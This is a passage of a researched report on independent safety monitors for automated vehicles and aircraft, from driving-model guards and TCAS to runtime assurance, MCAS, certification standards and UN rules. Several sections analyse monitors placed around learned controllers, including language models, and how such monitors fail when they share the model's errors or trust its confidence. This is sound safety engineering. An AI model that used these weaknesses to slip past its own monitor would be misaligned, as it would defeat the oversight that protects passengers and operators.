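In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind in a simulator, in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*. They left an existing driving model, TFv6, unchanged and placed the monitor, which they call a guard, between its output and the car. TFv6 learned to drive by imitation. It uses camera, radar and laser data to produce throttle, brake and steering commands.

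The guard checks each command against five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the car's speed. The obstacle rule uses a stopping margin based on RSS. The red-light rule uses the train's braking formula, rearranged to give the highest safe speed. With *d* metres left before the stop line and a deceleration of *a*, that speed is $\sqrt{2ad}$. At 50 metres and 4 m/s², it is 20 metres per second. If the car is going faster than the safe speed, the rule limits the throttle or requires braking.

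The guard then sends the car the permitted command closest to the model's command. If TFv6 outputs throttle when the pedestrian rule requires moderate braking, the guard applies the brakes and leaves the steering unchanged. If the model's command is within the limits, the guard sends it unchanged. The guard corrects one command at a time, whereas in runtime assurance, a design used in aviation, a monitor hands control to a separate trusted system.

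The researchers used 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Each pair presented the same hazard on the same road, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones.

| Result | TFv6 alone | TFv6 with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar routes completed successfully | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Unfamiliar routes completed successfully | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
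| Routes with a collision with the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard roughly halved two kinds of collision but caused more delay, and the share of routes that ran out of time rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The benefit came in unfamiliar scenes, where the model made more mistakes. In familiar ones, the guard's unnecessary interventions slightly outweighed the mistakes it prevented. The loss was larger on a second benchmark, made up of scenarios TFv6 already handled well, where the success rate fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent.

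The success rates for TFv6 without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while the researchers ran the guarded version themselves. Both used the same trained model and test rules, but differences between the runs could account for some of the change. The drop in collisions is large enough that the guard probably caused most of it.

Collisions remained partly because the guard relies on the object detections, map of the surroundings and planned path of the model it supervises. If the camera system misses a pedestrian, the guard may miss them too. Adding radar, which detects solid objects of any kind, reduced this risk. In one example, TFv6 accelerated towards a painted wall that it had mistaken for open road, and the radar triggered the brakes.

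The guard also relies on the model's planned path. When that path bends around an obstacle, the guard narrows the area it checks so that it does not block the manoeuvre. This avoids needless braking for parked cars, but it also means a bad plan can make the check less strict. None of the five rules covers school buses or closed lanes, so the guard could allow a Waymo-style error if the car did not come close to anything.

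*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that depends on the model even more, becoming more cautious as the model becomes less confident. In preliminary experiments on F1TENTH, a platform for small racing cars, it matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter under the conditions it was designed for, and was as safe as the most cautious fixed filter outside them. But a model can be confident and wrong, and the filter would then be less cautious just when it should intervene. The design therefore loses much of the advantage of an independent monitor, which is that nobody needs to trust the model.

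### Why roads are harder than rails

The main objection to using this approach on roads is that the monitor's proof is only as reliable as its information. A train at Eriksson's junction can go to track 1 or track 2, and a detector reports whether each is empty. A car can move in any direction the road allows, among drivers and pedestrians who may act unexpectedly, and its software has to infer all of this from sensor data such as images.

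Railway sensors can also fail more safely than car sensors. In Eriksson's interlocking, track 1 counts as empty only while an electrical input confirms it. If a wire breaks and the input is lost, the track counts as occupied and the signal stays red. This may delay trains, but stopping them is usually safe. When a car's camera misses a pedestrian, its output is the same as for an empty road, so the monitor allows the car to continue.

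The formula for following distance depends on assumptions about the road and other drivers. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that a safe gap on an icy hill is very different from one on flat, dry pavement. In the worked example, if the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s² while the front car still has grip, the required gap grows from 40 to about 206 metres. A car that always kept the larger gap would be too slow for anyone to want to use, but a car that adjusts its gap to conditions has to detect the ice before it needs to brake. The paper also warns that changing conditions can make a situation unsafe even if every vehicle has followed the rules.

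Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the formula assumes. If they assumed it could stop instantly, the gap in the example would be 65.4 metres, and they argue that such caution would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which would differ for wet roads, ice and snow. That would at least make the assumptions public and the same for every company, but it would not help a car that mistakes ice for a wet road.

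They also define the goal differently. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot prevent another driver from hitting it, so RSS aims to ensure that the automated car never causes a crash and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. This is a sensible basis for deciding responsibility, but passengers may take "provably safe" to mean that they won't be hurt, which RSS does not guarantee.

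To deal with uncertain perception, they propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. They aim for no more than one fatality in a billion hours of driving, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. So few hours would be enough because the probabilities of unrelated errors multiply. If each of two systems makes a dangerous error about once in 32,000 hours, and the errors are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours.

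The calculation depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. If 1 per cent of them have a shared cause, such as heavy rain, both systems will fail together about once in three million hours, more than 300 times as often as the target allows. Developers would therefore have to measure how often their sensors fail together, as well as how often each one fails. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues did not measure perception errors, and their guard shares most of its sensing with the driver it checks.

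## Independent systems that override wrong movements in aircraft

A train that loses its permission to proceed can stop and wait, but an airliner has to keep flying. A monitor that rejects an aircraft's movement must therefore supply a better one within seconds. Some aviation systems tell the pilots to climb or descend, regardless of what a controller has said, while others move the controls themselves. None of the accidents described below involved AI.

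### How TCAS finds a threat and commands a climb or descent

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an on-board computer that detects nearby aircraft without help from the ground. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study of a 2002 collision, explains that TCAS sends out a radio signal and the transponders on other aircraft reply. TCAS uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, closing speed and rough direction, and the replies also include its height. TCAS can detect aircraft up to 40 nautical miles ahead.

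TCAS then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest, which is roughly the distance between them divided by their closing speed. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so at 12 nautical miles they have 48 seconds left. Above 20,000 feet, 48 seconds is the threshold for a traffic advisory. The crew hears "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow on the display. The pilots should look for the aircraft but not manoeuvre, because TCAS measures direction too imprecisely to steer by.

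At 35 seconds, or 8.75 nautical miles in this example, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Each crew should reach 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. If both hold that rate for 25 seconds, the aircraft move 1,250 feet apart vertically. TCAS keeps recalculating and can command a faster climb or descent, or reverse the direction.

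TCAS does not use the controller's instructions, so a wrong clearance cannot cause it to issue a wrong command. However, it depends on the other aircraft's transponder. It cannot detect an aircraft without one, and it can issue only a traffic advisory for an aircraft that does not report its altitude. The pilots also have to carry out the command themselves, so TCAS cannot prevent a collision if they follow the controller instead.

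### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying west and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying north approached each other at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was handling all the area's traffic, moving between two radar screens about ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict warning on his screen. A German controller who saw the danger tried to call him three times but could not get through.

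The FAA's timeline, converted here to seconds before impact, shows how quickly the two sets of instructions came into conflict:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews get a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to flight level 350 |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
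| 25 | The Tupolev's crew reads it back correctly |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the traffic is at "2 o'clock" |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent while the controller is busy on another frequency |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, records 71 deaths.

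The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the commander answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was at two o'clock, which is ahead and to the right, when the Boeing was coming from the left. The readback was correct but did not help, because the instruction itself was wrong.

The Tupolev commander's choice to follow the controller was reasonable given his manual, which called the controller's instructions the most important tool and TCAS an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide also described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but the Boeing operator's manual made clear that crews should follow TCAS. Each crew did what its procedures led it to do. The BFU blamed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS command, and it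 listed the contradictory rules among the systemic causes. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the controller's Swiss employer, received the widest criticism.

TCAS should take priority over the controller because it coordinates the commands it gives to the two aircraft. A crew that follows the controller instead may move in the same direction as the aircraft it is trying to avoid. The controller usually learns of a TCAS command only when a pilot reports it. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the BFU's finding that the collision would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS. It adds that Japanese investigators also asked ICAO to give TCAS priority, in their report on a 2001 near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft. ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, and a TCAS command now takes precedence over a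 controller's instruction.

Engineers also changed the software, because a crew might still break the rule. In the Japanese near-collision and at Überlingen, one crew had moved opposite to its command, so both aircraft were climbing or descending together. The existing version could reverse a command in some encounters but did not handle this situation reliably. Version 7.1, published in 2008, allows more reversals. In a case like Überlingen, it could tell the Boeing to climb once the Tupolev was clearly not climbing.

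Version 7.1 also replaced the command "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off" because some pilots had moved the wrong way in response to the old wording. When an independent monitor relies on a person to carry out its commands, that person can misunderstand unclear wording, just as they can with a controller's instructions.

### Why no command came before the Reagan National collision

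The crew of flight 5342 got a traffic advisory while turning towards the runway, 19 seconds before the January 2025 collision. TCAS did not then command a climb, because it suppresses such commands when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet.

According to the NTSB, early versions of TCAS commanded crews who were landing to avoid aircraft that were waiting on the ground to take off. Newer transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, which makes these needless commands easier to prevent, but nobody lowered the limit. Investigators asked five pilots at the jet's airline where the limit was, and only one answered correctly.

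Suppressing fewer commands could produce more false ones. TCAS already issues many commands during routine flights, including when pilots are properly keeping their aircraft apart by sight. The NTSB warns that frequent nuisance alerts can make controllers respond poorly to critical ones, and cites research estimating that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts from the controllers' own warning system are a nuisance.

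The successor to TCAS, called ACAS X, is meant to give better warnings with fewer false ones. It still questions transponders but also uses ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite position and velocity about once a second. TCAS uses fixed rules to decide when to issue a command. Engineers instead gave ACAS X a probabilistic model of how aircraft might move, and computed in advance which advisory would work best in each situation. The NTSB describes this approach as based on machine learning, though the system does not go on learning in flight. FAA studies credit the airliner version, ACAS Xa, with a 20 per cent improvement in safety and 65 per cent fewer alerts. (Researchers have also tried to prove properties of neural networks developed for ACAS Xu, the drone version.)

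ACAS Xa would have warned the jet's crew about eight seconds earlier, but it has the same height limit as TCAS, so it would not have commanded a climb either. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested how much the limit mattered by simulating the encounter at least 100 times under each of several conditions, varying the errors in the position data. It counted a near-collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

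| Equipment in the simulation | Reduction in the risk of a near-collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with commands allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with commands allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr (the helicopter version) on the helicopter, with no change to the jet | More than 50% |

These results are strong for this one encounter, but they do not measure how many needless commands a lower limit would cause on ordinary landings. They also assume that the pilots would obey every command, the first within five seconds. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate a lower limit first, and to require it only if it proves safe.

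Engineers finished the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, but no airline was using the system when the NTSB reported in January 2026. Boeing and Airbus would not install it until Europe recognised it, which happened only in March 2025. No US rule requires airlines to replace TCAS. AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 396 to 10 for a bill to change this. AVweb's *ALERT Act Aviation Safety Bill Introduced in U.S. House* says that the bill, as introduced, would direct the FAA to require ACAS Xa on certain airplanes and ACAS Xr on helicopters around the busiest airports.

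The Senate had already passed a different bill, the ROTOR Act. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported on 18 November that negotiators had agreed to require equipment that receives ADS-B broadcasts but were still discussing the rules for military aircraft. Two days later, Daleo (2026), in *Congress' ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*, reported that Senator Jerry Moran thought the debate could extend into 2027. The NTSB's simulation suggests that a cockpit display using these broadcasts would have warned the jet's crew and given the helicopter's position 59 seconds before the collision.

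### Handing control to a trusted system

TCAS leaves the flying to the pilots. In runtime assurance, a monitor automatically switches control from an unproven controller to a trusted one before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. The unproven controller might be a neural network, a language model or any program too complicated to verify.

The design works in a repeating cycle:

1. The unproven controller proposes a command, such as a steep descent.
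2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the aircraft, and whether the trusted controller could still recover from there.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If the aircraft has reached the last point from which recovery is certain, called the switching boundary, the monitor hands control to the trusted controller.
5. The trusted controller levels off, climbs or does whatever else it was built to do. The monitor gives control back only when the aircraft is well inside the safe region, since otherwise the two controllers could keep alternating.

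The trusted controller only has to keep the aircraft safe, so it might be unable to follow a route or save fuel. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this difference in ability fundamental to the design.

The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while a system was running. If the new software malfunctioned, the older, simpler version could take over. The paper adds that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system, so no general-purpose monitor works with every model.

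The standards organisation ASTM International turned the approach into an aviation standard, F3269. The first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. The standard describes how a manufacturer can surround a complex function with trusted parts: a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The manufacturer must show that those parts are reliable enough for the danger involved, but can provide less evidence about the complex function. Following the standard does not prove that the chosen safety limit is right.

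### Where to put the switching boundary

Suppose a learned controller is flying a small aircraft that must stay at least 500 feet above the ground. It is descending at 50 feet per second (3,000 feet per minute). The monitor needs one second to detect the problem and switch, and the trusted controller can then slow the descent by 10 feet per second every second. The switch has to happen at this height:

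$$h_{\text{switch}} = h_{\min} + vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 500 + (50 \times 1) + \frac{50^2}{2 \times 10} = 675 \text{ feet}$$

Here $h_{\min}$ is the minimum height, *v* is the descent rate, *t* is the switching delay and *a* is how quickly the trusted controller can slow the descent. The aircraft loses 50 feet during the delay and another 125 feet as it levels off, which takes five seconds. At other descent rates, the results are:

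| Descent rate | Recovery time | Height lost | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 feet per second | 3.5 seconds | 56 feet | 556 feet |
| 50 feet per second | 6 seconds | 175 feet | 675 feet |
| 100 feet per second | 11 seconds | 600 feet | 1,100 feet |

A monitor that always switched at 675 feet would switch too late in the fastest descent, and the aircraft would level off only 75 feet above the ground. The boundary therefore has to rise with the descent rate, and it has to allow for errors in measured height and slow aircraft response. If the trusted controller could slow the descent by only 5 feet per second every second, the boundary for the middle case would rise to 800 feet. Each allowance makes the aircraft safer but causes more needless takeovers, just as cautious braking assumptions make trains run further apart.

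Like the railway and road monitors, this monitor would act whatever caused the wrong movement, whether a misheard clearance or a mix-up of altitude references like the one in Ramos Silva and Burke's drone tests. It would not detect a descent to the wrong level if that level was above 500 feet.

### Automatic recovery in fighter jets

The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to reach the last point at which it can still avoid the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up hard, then returns control to the pilot. In this case the unproven controller is the human pilot, who may have lost consciousness in a tight turn or be too focused on a target to notice the ground.

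During a 2016 training flight over Arizona, a student passed out in a high-g turn and his F-16 dived at supersonic speed. His instructor radioed him from another aircraft to recover, but he could not respond. Auto GCAS began to pull up at a little under 9,000 feet, and the aircraft levelled off above 4,000 feet. An ordinary ground-proximity warning would also have failed, because it relies on the pilot to respond.

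By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These cases are good evidence because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot has little chance of recovering by itself. But the count does not include any harm from unnecessary pull-ups, and avoiding the ground is easier than avoiding other aircraft because the ground is mapped and does not move.

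The designers ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not get in the pilot's way, then avoid collisions. The system waits until the last moment to intervene so that it doesn't interrupt deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it. A monitor that intervened earlier would probably prevent a few more crashes in theory, but pilots would be more likely to switch it off.

### Monitors around learned controllers

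Researchers have recently applied the same design to AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* covers foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that include language models. It describes a design in which a learned controller may act only while a monitor finds that the conditions for safe operation hold. The paper discusses real-time reachability, in which a program calculates the positions and speeds a vehicle could reach in the next few seconds. If any of these are unsafe, the monitor takes control away from the learned controller. The calculation has to finish in time to be useful, which limits how far ahead it can predict.

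*GURU* (2026) describes a system with many learned agents instead of a single controller. A proven tool checks their output. For aircraft, this could be a detect-and-avoid algorithm, which looks for conflicts with other traffic. A rules engine chooses between the agents' output and the tool's. If a language model dropped "after passing RIVER" from BAW123's clearance and proposed an immediate descent, the detect-and-avoid algorithm could detect a crossing aircraft from traffic data without needing the missing condition.

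*GURU* also cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about digital controls is a software fault that appears in every identical copy. Running the same language model twice and comparing the answers would offer little protection, because both copies could omit the same condition. The usual remedy is to build the second system differently.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tries to reduce needless takeovers by having the learned and trusted parts work together on perception, the stage at which software works out what is around the vehicle. An earlier design, Neural Simplex, passed limited information from the safe controller to the complex one so that the safe controller would have to take over less often. Passing information in that direction carries little risk, but passing it the other way can recreate the weakness of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard for cars, which shares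 the mistakes of the model it checks. None of these research designs has a service record comparable to that of Auto GCAS.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Critics of automatic overrides can point to the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) as a strong counterexample. Boeing fitted it to the 737 MAX because the airliner's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down if the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep while the crew was flying by hand with the flaps up. It was conventional software with a simple rule, much like the monitors that supporters of automatic overrides recommend.

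The aircraft had two sensors measuring this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Each activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. Boeing had raised this limit from 0.6 degrees during development. If the pilots countered the movement with the electric trim switches on their control columns, MCAS stopped, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. Pulling back on the column, which stopped other automatic nose-down trim on the 737, did not stop MCAS.

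On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, who used shorter trim inputs. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The night before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. That crew did not know that MCAS was the cause, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

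On 10 March 2019, the sensor that MCAS was using on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off and read about 75 degrees. By then Boeing had reminded pilots of the procedure for switching off the electric trim, and the crew followed it. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. The two accidents killed 346 people.

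Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted activation within seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this with the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. The analysis therefore relied on pilots to correct an automatic system without good evidence that they would manage it. After the first accident, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody fixed the design.

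Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA cleared a redesign in November 2020:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One at a time | Compares both, and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more |
| Activations | Could repeat as long as the reading stayed high | One each time the angle becomes too steep |
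| Pilots' ability to counter it | Repeated activations could overpower the control column | Pilots can always counter it with the column alone |
| Training | No mention of MCAS in the manuals | Simulator training that includes MCAS |

Boeing also changed the flight control computers so that they check each other's commands to the tail.

Defenders of independent monitors argue that MCAS broke the rules of sound design. In Simplex, the component with the strongest evidence behind it takes over from the one with weaker evidence. MCAS did the reverse, because its software relied on a single unchecked input and repeatedly took control of the tail from pilots who had working instruments. It had no independent check on its commands and no safe limit on their total effect. Auto GCAS, by contrast, makes one recovery and then returns control to the pilot, and its first requirement is to do no harm.

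This defence is stronger because its standards predate the accidents. Sha described Simplex 17 years before the first crash, and ASTM published F3269 a year before it. It is still uncomfortable that Boeing's engineers and the FAA approved MCAS without recognising the danger. A simple rule was not enough to make MCAS safe. The rule worked as written, but the danger came from its input and from the limits on what the pilots could do about it. A monitor that can move an aircraft needs its own safety case, which should cover what happens when the monitor is wrong.

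Overriding the crew can be right in one emergency and fatal in another. The Tupolev's crew should have obeyed their automated system, but the Lion Air crew needed to shut theirs off. Pilots could tell these situations apart more easily if they knew which systems could intervene and what a false intervention looked like.

The fix that worked for MCAS may not work for a language-model pilot. MCAS can switch itself off when its two sensors disagree, because the 737 MAX flies acceptably without it and the human pilots are still there. If a monitor around a language model switched itself off, the unproven model would be left in control of the aircraft. The monitor would need a third sensor to settle the disagreement, or a trusted controller that could fly the aircraft safely without the disputed measurement.

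## The view that the model itself must be shown reliable before use

A monitor protects only against the dangers its designers listed. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard for cars, for instance, had no rule about school buses. Unless a person notices an unlisted danger, the vehicle's only protection is a model that chooses correctly. Under the third view, the developer must therefore show that the model is reliable before it controls anything.

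A more reliable model also makes a monitored vehicle safer. Suppose a model proposes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the vehicle makes a dangerous movement about once in a million hours. That is still 1,000 times as often as aviation standards allow for the worst failures. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes would cut the rate of dangerous movements to a tenth, and the monitor would have to intervene less often.

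### How aviation matches evidence to consequences

Aviation regulators limit how often a failure may occur according to the harm it could do. A failure that could destroy a large aircraft, which they call catastrophic, must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per flight hour). A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can measure such a rate before an aircraft enters service.

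For hardware, engineers can combine the known failure rates of individual parts. Software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur. Regulators therefore ask for a more thorough development process as the consequences get worse, and do not ask for a failure rate for the software itself. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, divides this process into levels:

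| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit on the failure, per flight hour | Objectives the software must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries, or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major: injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
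| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000, for reference | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 |

The limits apply to the failure from all causes, including hardware. Setting the right level also depends on judging the consequences correctly. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in ordinary flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it.

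Much of the work under DO-178C is tracing each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. For example, TCAS suppresses climb commands when an aircraft is descending and below 900 feet. An engineer can point to the line of code that checks these two conditions. At level A, tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. If an inspector finds a line of code that no requirement explains, the developer has to justify or remove it.

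A neural network has no such line. Its behaviour comes from thousands or billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight represents 900 feet. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, so a few tests can execute every line of it yet show almost nothing about how the network would respond to a different input. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis by the engineering standards body SAE International, explains why certifiers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI.

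### Learning assurance

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposes to fill this gap with learning assurance. Its March 2024 guidance defines this as planned work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The model must also meet its requirements, cope with disturbances and generalise, which means performing adequately on data it has never seen.

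For software that turns controllers' calls into structured commands, the work might look like this:

1. The developer defines the operating conditions, such as English calls on one airport's tower frequencies, up to a stated level of noise.
2. The developer collects recordings that represent those conditions and labels them correctly. If few of the recordings contain an execution condition, the developer has to find more that do.
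3. The developer trains the model and keeps a record of the data, settings and software versions.
4. Testers check the model on recordings that played no part in training, including noisy and unusual ones.
5. The developer explains why the test results should hold for calls that nobody has recorded yet, and how the company would notice in service if they did not.

Defining the operating conditions first prevents a developer from relying on an easier test. If the stated conditions include real radio audio, results on clean transcripts would not count as evidence.

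The developer still has to decide how to write the conditions down. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, notes that EASA specifies certain properties of these definitions but gives no guidance on their format or how to produce them. Werner proposes a method for producing them, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies such a method to collision avoidance. A vague definition would weaken every later step, because nobody could tell whether the recordings represent the conditions.

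EASA does not yet accept learning assurance for functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Under its 2024 guidance, a component trained on labelled examples may not contain parts at level A or B, the two highest, because developers have no accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives. A component that learns from unlabelled data is limited to level D or below. Designers can normally assign a lower level to a part if an independent part backs it up, but EASA does not yet allow this within a machine-learning component.

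### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned to publish it in 2026.

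The draft guidance that EASA (2026) released in June also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with the human user far away or absent. Language models were still a subject for research sessions at EASA's AI conference in September, according to AVweb.

Manufacturers also need an agreed method of meeting such rules. SAE International and its European partner, EUROCAE, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. It is writing one standard with two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave 31 December 2026. Neither organisation appears to have published the standard yet.

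### What the road standards cover

Carmakers have several standards that deal with different reasons for the same dangerous movement. A car that drives on against an officer's order could involve all three of these:

| Standard | What it covers | How the car might disobey the officer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A memory fault erases the record that an officer stopped the lane |
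| ISO 21448 | Danger without any fault, because the design or the sensors are inadequate or people misuse the system in foreseeable ways | A lorry hides the officer, and the software treats the road as clear |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety problems specific to AI, including those that come from training data | The training images show few officers in rain capes at night |

ISO 26262 works much like the aviation levels. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises, and whether people could keep control. A driverless car has nobody to regain control, so the last factor can do little to lower the rating. ISO 21448 fits Waymo's reported failures better, because the cars' hardware seems to have worked and the software did what its design led it to do. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on choosing data and on training and testing models.

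UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, with evidence for each claim. The case must cover the operating conditions, the sensors and learned components, maintenance, the people in and around the vehicle, and what the company will measure in service. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls for the developer to address and requires an independent assessment. It does not set a pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate.

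### A safety case for obeying a stop gesture

The main claim might be: "When an authorised person signals the car to stop, it stops and stays stopped until released." A short version of the case could divide this into six smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the gesture in time to stop | Tests with recorded and staged gestures, reported separately for light, weather, clothing and distance | An officer uses a gesture that the tests did not include |
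| The car applies the order to the right lane | Staged tests at intersections with several lanes | The officer is facing between two lanes |
| The car remembers the order when it can't see the officer | A proof or exhaustive test of the software that stores the order | The tracking software loses the officer and deletes the order with the track |
| Only a listed event cancels the order | The same proof, plus tests of how reliably the car recognises each event | The car responds to a wave meant for another driver |
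| If nothing cancels the order, the car asks for help before moving | Tests of remote assistance, including wrong answers | The agent reports that the officer has left when a lorry is hiding them |
| The company notices when a car disobeys | A review of every case in which a car moved after a stop gesture | A car that never recognised the gesture records nothing to review |

The claim about memory could have the strongest evidence. The software needs only two states, stopped and released, and a short list of events that switch it between them. Engineers could check every combination of state and event, as Eriksson did with a railway signal. A reviewer would also ask for a road test in which a lorry hides the officer, the situation that reportedly led to the Waymo crash in May 2026.

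The claims about recognition depend on a learned model, so the evidence for them is statistical. A car that remembers its instructions perfectly can still move when it shouldn't if it mistakes an officer's wave to someone else for its own signal to go. The safety case as a whole is therefore weaker than the proof, which is its strongest part, and a company that advertised only the proof would mislead its passengers.

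Critics can raise the same objection to safety cases as to monitors, because the people who write a case may also fail to think of the lorry. They may search less thoroughly than an outsider would, since they usually work for the company that wants to put the vehicle into service. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, and no AI was involved. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the dangers that mattered, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe. An independent assessor with the power to reject a case reduces this risk if the assessor looks for missing hazards as well as checking the listed ones.

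### The United Nations rules for driverless vehicles

Regulators have nevertheless made the safety case central to the first global rules for automated driving. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). One text, a UN Regulation that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) indicates is number 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, lets other countries, including the United States and Canada, write matching rules into their own systems.

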